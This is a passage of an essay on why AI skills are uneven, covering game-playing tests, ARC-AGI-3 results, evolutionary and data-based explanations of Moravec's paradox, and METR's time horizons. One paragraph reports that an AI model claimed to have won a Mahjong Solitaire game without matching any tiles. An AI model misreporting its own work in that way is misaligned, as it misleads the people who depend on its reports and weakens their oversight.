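Besiroglu proposed a harder test to Patel, in which a model would download an arbitrary game from Steam, an online shop for computer games, and play it to the end. The game should be new to the model, preferably released after the model's training data ended, with no tutorials and no earlier version that people had discussed online.

Three runs from 2026 each met part of this test:

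- **A new game.** GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But it is the sequel to a well-known card game, and a daily challenge is a single run.
- **A game by an amateur author.** *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes how Claude formed three wrong theories about one puzzle and almost left behind the lantern it needed, before going back and solving it. The author checked that no hints had leaked to the model. The game had no pictures to interpret.
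- **A long game in three dimensions.** GPT-6 Astra finished *Portal* with about 3,300 calls to its tools, at a cost of less than $600, as Notebookcheck reported. *Portal* dates from 2007, so there is no shortage of walkthroughs.

None of these runs combined everything Besiroglu asked for. In Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, the game researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues proposed a much stricter test. A model would have to win all of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time a person would take. They thought the field was nowhere near this. Togelius's university, NYU Tandon, made the related objection in *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* that language models often succeeded only with elaborate software written for the particular game. The later runs of *FireRed* from the screen alone weaken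 that objection, but they do not show that a model can handle a hundred different games.

Learning from practice may be a separate weakness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. In July, the researchers found little evidence that the models learned from their mistakes. A person who played it ten times would normally improve without trying.

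Office software is closer to most people's work than games are, but the evidence about it is less complete. In *Running the Gauntlet*, people with no special expertise completed more than 80% of a set of difficult computer tasks, and the agents tested completed far fewer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computer Agent Arena* that fixed benchmarks cover few kinds of software and that their answers can leak into training data, so high scores on other tests of computer use may be weak evidence of ability.

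Researchers also cannot rely on what an agent reports about its own work. AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, that reported winning a game of Mahjong Solitaire when it had not matched a single pair of tiles.

### The ARC-AGI games

The clearest measurements of how machines handle unfamiliar tasks come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests by the AI researcher François Chollet. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles. The third, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is far better than ordinary human play.

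In mid-2026 ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the tests, still described the games as easy for humans and hard for AI. In May its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both of these leading models. By September that had changed completely. The later scores here come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the most recent standard scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

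| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

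With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises older material when the record gets too long. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the other seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Chollet told The Decoder (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*) that different settings for different companies were acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

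GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it did this by turning each game into a set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track events. This complicates the rarity argument. Exploring a strange place and working out what to do there is an ordinary human ability, but Astra did it through formal reasoning, which is a rare one. An impressive skill can apparently sometimes replace an ordinary skill that a machine lacks. This may work less well where the rules are less tidy. Astra didn't need eyesight or speed, because the ARC games wait for each move and, according to OpenAI, the model receives every frame as text.

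Cheaper models can have this ability too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an openly available model running on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. Frieder's team did not train the system on the test games.

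### Dismissing a machine because it fails at something easy

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but had scored only 7.8% on the ARC games. Anyone who judged it by the conjecture would have expected far too much of it in the games, while someone who had only seen it play might have wrongly dismissed it as stupid. Both judgements assume that skill at one task predicts skill at another in machines as it does in people.

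The harness caused much of the poor score. OpenAI found that it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long enough. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, but the gap between the two harnesses in ARC Prize's later results supports its explanation.

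Barnett complained to Erdil that some critics search through many tasks for one that a language model does badly. He thought this was unfair because the models were improving so broadly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they had gone within a year from scoring little better than guessing to beating the graduate students hired for comparison. Erdil replied that everyone is bad at something and most people are still useful, whereas the models were far less useful than a person with their knowledge would be. He thought people cited the odd failures in a clumsy attempt to identify what the models lacked.

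Both have a point, and the difference can be tested. A failure is good evidence of a general weakness if it appears across many ordinary tasks and persists after reasonable changes to the harness. Operator's trouble with buttons met the first condition better than failure on a single trick question would have. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% did not meet the second condition.

A related habit, known as the AI effect, is to stop calling a skill intelligent once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Chess is the usual example, because once computers had won, many people decided that it was only calculation.

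This change of mind was partly reasonable. People had valued chess as a sign of wider ability, and the chess programs showed that a machine could play brilliantly without that wider ability. But it is a mistake to change the standard after every success, because then no result can ever prove you wrong. Besiroglu and Erdil avoided this by saying in advance what would change their minds.

ARC Prize uses its tests to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, and openly replaces a test when models catch up. According to Faisal, the next version is due in early 2027 and will require genuinely new ideas. If so, the series will have moved from puzzles almost anyone can solve towards something few people do well.

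### Do a machine's skills go together after all?

The claim that skills can come apart in machines has a long history. In her 2021 paper, Mitchell listed four fallacies that had led AI researchers to expect too much too soon:

- Success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and hard tasks are hard for both.
- Words such as "understand", applied to a program, describe what it really does.
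- Intelligence is all in the brain and can be separated from the body.

The case for calling the first one a fallacy has held up worst. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps towards general intelligence included the chess computer Deep Blue, which turned out to be a dead end for that goal. But they also included GPT-3, and OpenAI's later models grew out of the same approach. Barnett objected to the contrast between narrow and general AI because he expected systems to become more general gradually, with no clear point where they changed from one to the other.

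If that is right, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. ARC Prize's results allow a rough check. Between July and November 2026 it listed 19 entries with scores on both the second set of puzzles and the interactive games. Eight of the nine best on the puzzles were also among the nine best at the games. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.

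This strong correlation probably exaggerates how closely the abilities are linked. Both tests come from the same designers and reward abstract reasoning. The list also mixes harnesses, and many of the highest game scores come from the more helpful one. A better check would compare exam-like benchmarks with ordinary office work, using the same models and harness.

A correlation between rankings is also of little use for predicting how well a particular model will do. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.4% in the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles but only 2.6% in the games.

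## Why skills everyone has might be hard to build

The usual explanation for why machines lack ordinary skills is that evolution had far longer to refine those skills than reasoning. Moravec proposed it in 1988, and Erdil reformulated it in 2024 using estimates of how much a brain computes and how much information a genome can hold. Other researchers think biology has little to do with it, and look instead at how much training data is available for a task and how quickly there is feedback on whether a machine has succeeded.

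### Moravec's explanation

In a passage of *Mind Children* that Gurevich and Blass quote, Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He argued that it works only because of a much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of how to sense and move. He thought abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old, while the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement had a billion years of experience behind them. Seeing feels easier than reasoning because people are superb at seeing and still bad at reasoning.

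*Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) describes a clerk doing sums. The clerk recognises digits with the abilities that once picked out berries and mushrooms, and holds a pencil as earlier people held hunting sticks. But most of what the clerk's brain does interferes with the task. The feel of the chair, a noise down the hall or a family worry can spoil the calculation, and much of the clerk's effort goes into shutting them out. A machine has no such distractions, and Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator needed only a few cogwheels to add numbers faster and more reliably than a person could.

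This explains arithmetic well, but age alone does not make a skill hard to copy. Erdil's counterexample is basic communication, a very old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can talk. Erdil kept Moravec's basic idea but tried to work out how much evolution could have improved a skill, as well as how long it has existed.

### How much a brain computes

If brains had far more processing power than computers, nobody would need a theory of old and new skills, so Erdil began by estimating that power. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counted each firing as roughly one operation, which gives his figure of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. A person of about 30 has lived for roughly a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) seconds, so their brain has performed a total of 10<sup>23</sup>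 to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP while learning.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gave a wider range after consulting more than 30 experts. He thought synapses fire less often than Erdil assumed, but allowed up to 100 operations per firing, and arrived at 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Over a billion seconds, that is 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Carlsmith noted that such a number estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain, not how much the brain contains, just as someone can estimate how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge that has no bricks in it.

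Erdil estimated that the leading models of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a brain and learned from far more data. He told Barnett that until about 2022, a shortage of computing power could have explained why machines lagged behind people, but that this explanation had become harder to defend. He concluded that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks at which people still outperform machines. That advantage does not extend to every task, since even a mid-sized language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them fairly accurately.

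Energy use allows a rough comparison between brains and language models without counting a brain's operations. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) put the brain's power at about 20 watts and the electricity for training a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in a billion seconds, so the training run uses roughly 9,000 times as much. Part of that difference arises because chips spend much of their energy moving data between memory and processor, so the ratio overstates the difference in efficiency between the learning methods.

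### What fits in a genome

Erdil next considered how much of the brain's ability evolution could have passed on directly. He gave the size of the human genome, about 3 billion base pairs, as 400 MB, which is too low. DNA has four letters, so each base pair needs two bits, and the genome comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. Erdil's figure is close to what one bit per pair would give. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument five years before Erdil, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), using an upper limit of 1 GB.

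The correction makes no difference to the conclusion. Storing the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 TB.

| Estimate of the genome's capacity | Size | How many times larger the list of synapse strengths is |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 400 MB | 250,000 |
| Two bits per base pair | 750 MB | 133,000 |
| Zador's upper limit | 1 GB | 100,000 |

Zador counted differently and found a bigger mismatch. Recording which of 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need about 460 TB, without including the strengths of the synapses. Erdil also mentioned that a human genome compresses to 4 MB, but that figure measures only how one person's genome differs from another's, and the question here is what everyone inherits.

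The genome therefore cannot specify each connection in the brain. Erdil concluded that it holds only a general plan, including the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that people acquire the rest during their lives. If that is right, the billion years of evolutionary experience Moravec described must have made the brain good at learning to see and move, rather than being stored in it as experience.

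Zador drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic, arguing that most animal behaviour is inborn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrows. In a set of slides, Zador wrote, "Animal learning is no better than machine learning". A small genome can produce such behaviour because it contains rules for wiring, and a short rule can specify any number of connections. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

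In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and a colleague tested whether short rules could produce a useful neural network. They took a network with about 600,000 parameters that read handwritten digits, and trained a second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the first. Then they rebuilt the large network from the small one's predictions, trained it a little more, and repeated the process. Eventually the rebuilt network read 94% of digits correctly before any further training, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network. With the parameters compressed more than a thousandfold, it still read 79% correctly.

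In this experiment, the bottleneck mostly passed on knowledge of the task. The rebuilt network started from a higher level but learned no faster, and its knowledge of digits did not help it learn to recognise clothes. In a harder test with colour photographs, though, the compressed early layers did help with a new task, reading house numbers. The result shows that Erdil's arithmetic rules out inheriting a list of connections but not inheriting ability. It does not show how much ability people inherit. Reading digits is a simple task, a real genome would have to compress the brain at least a hundred times more, and Zador acknowledges that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

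The disagreement affects the comparison between brains and machines. Developers usually start a network from random values, so training has to supply what a person gets from both evolution and childhood. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would describe such training as accurately as "supervised learning" does. If he is right, the figure of 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP leaves out most of what made a person capable, and the brain's advantage may be a better starting point rather than a better way of learning. Either advantage would still be greatest in skills that evolution had a long time to refine.

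### Which skills evolution refined

According to Erdil, evolution heavily optimised a skill only if the skill is old and being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even in a laboratory, where resistance to an antibiotic is extremely valuable to bacteria, resistant bacteria can take hundreds of generations to become the majority. Erdil's argument also assumes that there were better designs left to find. If evolution had quickly reached the best possible eye, another hundred million years would not have improved it.

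Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but Erdil argues that selection for it was weak until human culture began to develop quickly, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the others around it communicate badly. He considers the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees too new to meet both conditions. This is plausible, but only if better reasoning required many changes that built on one another. At 25 years a generation, 100,000 years is 4,000 generations, which is long enough for many simple traits to spread.

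Evolution also refined bodies. Zador and colleagues note that a human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, that tendons store and release energy as an animal runs, and that the retina compresses visual information before sending it to the brain. When people turn their heads, a reflex steadies their gaze within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cerebral cortex to be involved, and the cerebellum readjusts the reflex over hours or days if they get new glasses. The researchers complain that one team usually designs a robot's body and another its control system. Physical skills may therefore be hard to copy partly because they depend on sensors and materials, where a better learning algorithm would be of limited use.

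Nobody can measure how strongly selection acted on speech or reasoning in the distant past, so it is easy to adjust the explanation to fit each case. Erdil proposed estimating the strength of selection from how much people's performance varies today. He expects heavy selection to leave little variance, which is why nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's. High variance suggests weak selection, so he expects AI to automate a task earlier if the best people are much better at it than the median person after the same amount of training.

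If this variance rule is right, the wide gap in ability that makes a task look difficult to people may mean that evolution never optimised humans for it and that machines have only weak human performance to beat.

### The chess example

Erdil's main example is chess, because players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent does. A club player might be rated 1200 and a world champion 2800, a gap of 1,600 points, so the champion should outscore the club player by about 10,000 to 1.

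Erdil told Barnett that it took about 100,000-fold growth in computing and software progress for machines to cross that gap. Human brains differ little in size or energy use. He inferred that people vary so much at chess because evolution never optimised the brain for it, which leaves room for chance differences in genes, upbringing and culture. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the related argument that evolution specialised people for survival, and that even the best human players are poor at chess compared with machines.

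Other estimates of the gap are larger. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing power went with a gain of 242 points. They also report that the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, charted a rise in chess machines' ratings from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-millionfold.

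| Basis of the estimate | Points gained per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed for 1,600 points |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 320 | 5 |
| Moravec's chart | 271 | 5.9 |
| Thompson and colleagues | 242 | 6.6 |
| Deep Blue team | 200 | 8 |

These figures support Erdil's claim that the gap is huge, but its size depends on the programs used to measure it. Thompson and colleagues report that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop computer, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors. Moravec estimated that chess machines reached Kasparov's level with about 3% of a brain's processing power, and suggested that Kasparov might be able to apply 3% of his own to the game. A club player who was 100,000 times less efficient would then be applying 0.00003%. Nobody has measured such percentages in a brain, and people do not choose moves by searching millions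 of positions.

The comparison with metabolism is also unfair, because Erdil measures chess by the computing a machine needs and the body by what it achieves. A modest difference in results can require an enormous difference in computing. Thompson and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing improves a three-day weather forecast by only a third of a degree, so a forecast one degree better takes a thousand times as much. To compare chess with sprinting, we would need to know how much more computing a robot needs to run like a champion than like an average person, and Erdil doesn't give that figure.

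The example also breaks his condition about equal training, because champions have usually studied far more than club players. The blog post *Becoming an expert* describes a player who gained almost 1,200 points in eight years on the way to becoming a grandmaster. At the rate Thompson and colleagues found, that improvement within one person's brain has the same effect as about five tenfold increases in computing.

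Practice does not explain all the variation in skill, however. The same post reports that Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined earlier studies in 2014 and found that deliberate practice explained 26% of the variation in performance at games, 21% in music, 18% in sport and less than 1% in professions. The rest includes differences in teaching and starting age, and errors in measuring skill, so it need not be genetic, but it could include the kind of variation Erdil had in mind.

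If people vary greatly at a task, a machine may match the weakest of them early and still take decades to beat the best. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines reached the level of a human beginner by 1957 and did not exceed the highest human rating until 2006. The rule does not mention this gap, so "automated earlier" could mean either matching the weakest people or beating the best.

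### Hard cases for the variance rule

Fluent speech is a more serious problem for the rule than anything in the chess example. Almost everyone can hold a conversation, so the rule predicts that machines would learn to do so late. Yet fluent chatbots arrived before robots that could do ordinary housework. Erdil says this is because language evolved recently and there is plenty of text to learn from. Both reasons are sensible, but neither involves variance.

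Most adults in rich countries also read competently, and their ability varies little because nearly everyone went to school. Evolution cannot have optimised people for reading, since writing is only a few thousand years old. Other skills vary little because they are very simple. For example, nearly everybody can tell whether a light is on, and a cheap sensor can do the same. Low variance in a skill therefore would not prove heavy selection, even if heavy selection always produced low variance.

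Physical skills are harder to classify than the rule suggests. In the comments on a repost of Erdil's essay, Stuart Buck objected that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however much they trained. Another reader replied that the rule covers only activities that people have done for a very long time, such as walking and running. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine, which is 4.5 times as long. An ordinary person given 4.5 times as long to think as a top chess player would still lose the game.

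With that reply, the rule still holds for running, but gymnastics depends on balance and muscle control, which are as old as running. The spread in ability is wide if we call the skill "gymnastics" and narrow if we call it "keeping one's balance". Barnett's example of assembling IKEA furniture also depends on how the skill is described. He used it to show how little people differ at handling objects, and suggested that those who take longer may mostly get tired of it. But a comparison of cabinetmakers, who also handle wood and screws, would show a much wider spread.

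Buck also gave a simpler explanation: people underrate such skills because nobody remembers learning to walk or talk. This could explain the misjudgement without variance, but not why those skills are hard to build into machines. Erdil himself called variance one signal among many and told Barnett that there were counterexamples. On the evidence so far, variance seems a weak signal, most useful for comparing tasks that are otherwise similar.

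### Data and feedback

The success of chatbots fits a different explanation, that machines learn a task when there is a lot of data on it. As part of his account, Erdil expects tasks to be automated earlier when a model can learn from far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime, because extra data can make up for worse algorithms.

Image recognition shows how large that substitution can be. Zador described a system that learned from more than 10 million labelled examples how to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to collect that many answers. Seeing is old and valuable, so the evolutionary account predicts that it would be hard for machines, and it was until developers had enough labelled photographs and fast enough chips.

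Reporting bias could also make common skills hard to build, because people tend to write down the fewest instructions for the skills they most widely share, whatever the evolutionary history of those skills. Machines would then have less data to learn from. Zador and colleagues give the example of the word "heavy". Children spend months picking things up before they learn it, while a language model starts from how often the word appears near other words. Robots face the same difficulty because recorded movements are scarce.

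Still, the amount of data cannot explain why people need so little of it. A colt has no more recordings of walking than a robot does, yet it walks on the day it is born. It can do this because of inherited structure, which machines sometimes manage without by using data. A complete explanation probably needs both inherited structure and data.

A skill may also be hard to build because good feedback on it is scarce. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that law is different because no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good. He calls whatever supplies that answer a "verifier". Chess is a verifiable task because a person or program can check the result quickly and reliably. Narayanan adds that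 medical reasoning may also be limited by what anyone knows about medicine. Both problems limit people as well as machines, so on this view evolution has little to do with the difficulty.

Physical tasks show that trials have to be easy to repeat as well as give quick feedback. A robot that drops a glass gets an immediate and unmistakable result, but somebody has to sweep up and find another glass before it can try again. Zador and colleagues mention the inability to reset as one reason the physical world is harder for machines than a game. Evolution overcame this through trials on enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

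The best-known examples of Moravec's paradox can't show which explanation is right, because all the explanations make the same predictions about chess and about handling objects. The table shows roughly what each explanation would have predicted.

| Task | Evolutionary history | Variance rule | Data | Feedback | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Early | Early | Early | Early | A machine beat the world champion in 1997 |
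| Recognising objects in photographs | Late | Late | Early, once labelled photographs were plentiful | Early, once labelled photographs were plentiful | Rapid progress from about 2012 |
| Fluent conversation | Fairly early | Late | Early | Unclear | Early 2020s |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Late | Late | Late | Late | Still difficult in 2026 |

The two middle rows are more informative, and they support the explanation based on data. Feedback is unclear for conversation because judging whether a reply is good takes time, although when a model learns by predicting the next word, each prediction can be checked against the text. A useful test would be a task that is new to evolution but offers little data and slow feedback, such as running a large company. Evolutionary history and variance both suggest that it should be easy for machines. Erdil expected a severe shortage of data to hold them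 back, and forecast that AI would make managers much more productive without replacing them. He gave considerable weight to data where it conflicted with the evolutionary argument.

### Can reasoning be separated from older skills?

Narayanan has a deeper objection to the evolutionary explanation, which he calls highly dubious. He accepts that reasoning is new but points out that it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the rest. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Narayanan replies that such programs worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. Reasoning about real situations takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines.

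Moravec was closer to this position than the popular version of his paradox suggests. He said from the start that reasoning depends on older knowledge. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he noted that proofs in geometry rely on a deep ability to see shapes and symmetries, and he doubted that reasoning programs would ever acquire common sense. He expected robots to develop roughly as animals had, starting with perception and ending with reasoning.

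Several researchers who study brains or child development agree that basic abilities come before abstract reasoning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes abstract reasoning as an easy step, but only once a system has robust perception, action and planning. Zador argued in 2019 that if engineers could match a mouse's intelligence, human intelligence might be only a small step further, because the human brain seems to use no fundamentally new principles. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) argues that children build complex abilities on simple ones, so a language model that skipped the simple ones may reason well in one setting and fail when the details change.

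Language models are hard to reconcile with this view. Zador wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Models have since become fluent and solved open problems in mathematics, although nobody had first built a machine with the abilities of a mouse. *Growing AI Like A Child* acknowledges that its explanation may fail if different kinds of system can produce robust reasoning in different ways. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further and argues that a system can be intelligent without any physical intuition. It adds that a machine could in theory learn such intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier.

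Evidence from the brain also gives some support for separation. Zador and colleagues note that in adults the language network is anatomically distinct from the systems behind other kinds of thinking. They take this as a reason not to judge intelligence by language alone. It also suggests that language can work without much of the rest, at least once someone has learned it. It does not show that a child could learn language without first seeing and handling things.

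Narayanan's objection is therefore too strong if it means that no machine can reason well without an animal's abilities. Mathematics is a clear counterexample, although its fixed rules and checkable proofs make it the kind of closed field where he expects machines to succeed. A weaker version of his claim is that reasoning about open-ended matters, such as a legal dispute or a research programme, still depends on common sense. Language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text, which neither Moravec nor the builders of STRIPS anticipated. But progress in mathematics alone cannot show whether they have enough for such work.

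## Whether the pattern is real or an effect of which tasks we look at

The case for Moravec's paradox consists mostly of examples, and people tend to pick examples that surprise them. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Narayanan argued that nobody had tested the claim properly. Testing it would require sampling tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plotting the two measures against each other. Researchers instead discuss the tasks they find interesting.

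Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is. Programmers solve thousands of these without anyone remarking on it. Other tasks are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting share prices, and people seldom discuss them because there is so little progress to report. Playing football interests researchers because people show that it can be done and machines cannot yet do it well. Searching the web interests companies because machines do it far better than people could. Anyone who considers only tasks like football and web search will conclude that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

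An older forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, attributes the pattern to memory instead. People forget the cases that turn out as they expected, so only the surprising ones come to mind. Both explanations resemble reporting bias, since the unremarkable cases go unmentioned.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each kind, and people discuss only a fifth of the uninteresting ones.

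| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 discussed | 25 tasks, all discussed |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all discussed | 25 tasks, 5 discussed |

Because the table is symmetrical, the correlation is the share of tasks on which people and machines match minus the share on which they differ. Among all 100 tasks, 50 match and 50 differ, so the correlation is 0. Among the 60 that people discuss, 10 match and 50 differ, so the correlation is strongly negative, at (10 − 50) / 60, or −0.67.

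The same filter could hide a positive relationship. If 80 of the 100 tasks matched and 20 differed, the true correlation would be 0.6. If people discussed all the tasks that differ but only a fifth of those that match, they would see 20 that differ and 16 that match, and the correlation would appear to be −0.11. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the argument removes the support for a negative relationship but doesn't show that there is none.

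Some benchmarks are known to be filtered in this way. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consist of questions chosen because the best models of the time got them wrong. Such benchmarks will contain many tasks that are unusually hard for models, however common those tasks are elsewhere.

One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the site that published Narayanan's essay, replied that the paradox was never meant to cover every task. In the reader's view, it only expressed the irony that a simple computer can play chess easily but cannot fill a dishwasher. This narrower claim is true, and the selection argument does not refute it. But forecasters use the paradox to predict what machines will do next, and a few striking exceptions would not help them do that.

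### Which tasks are hard for both?

Narayanan's sorting of tasks is open to dispute. Another reader objected that football is hard for most people to learn, while searching the web is easy but slow and boring. Narayanan and this reader meant different things by "hard".

His treatment of NP-complete problems needs a larger correction. He puts these among the tasks that are hard for everyone, and says there are strong mathematical reasons to think they will always be hard for AI. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. One example is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list without exceeding a given distance.

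Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for these problems, although nobody has proved it. A method is "fast" in this sense if its running time, even in the worst case, grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. People cannot solve the worst cases efficiently either, so NP-completeness is not a limit specific to machines. It also does not make typical cases hard, and in practice many of these problems are easy for machines but hard for people. Sudoku is NP-complete when the grid can be any size, but a computer solves a newspaper puzzle in a fraction of a second. Software has also found the shortest possible route through tens of thousands of points, which nobody could do by hand.

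The forum post likewise listed protein folding as hard for both people and machines, but a commenter pointed out that the program AlphaFold now makes mistakes mainly on proteins that are also hard for experts or unknown to them. Tasks can stop being hard for machines as technology improves, so any test of the pattern has to specify a date.

### Three claims about the relationship

People who cite the paradox may mean any of three claims:

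- Tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. This is the popular version.
- Difficulty for people says little about difficulty for machines. Erdil wrote that the one "at best weakly correlates" with the other.
- Within one domain, such as arithmetic, harder tasks are harder for both, but the relationship breaks down between domains.

Erdil considers brains similar enough to artificial neural networks that we should expect some correlation between the two, but he thinks the uneven effects of natural selection have obscured it.

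The claim about domains comes from a commenter on the forum post, who suggested that the range from easy to very difficult for a person is a narrow band on a much longer scale. A person may find it easy to manipulate three symbols and very difficult to manipulate thirty, while both are trivial for a computer. For object recognition, the human band may lie near the limit of what computers can do.

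An invented example shows how this could produce the popular version. Three arithmetic tasks have difficulties of 7, 8 and 9 for people and 1, 2 and 3 for machines. Three object-handling tasks have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 for people and 7, 8 and 9 for machines. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is 1 within each domain but −0.86 across all six tasks.

### METR's time horizons

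The best evidence about a single domain comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out a particular type of program from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable attempt. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task.

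A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, its chance of success is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

where β measures how strongly human time matters. On these tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

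The logarithm of the time a task took people explained about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success. According to METR's summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at those that took over about four hours. In software, then, tasks that are harder for people, at least in the sense of taking longer, are also harder for machines.

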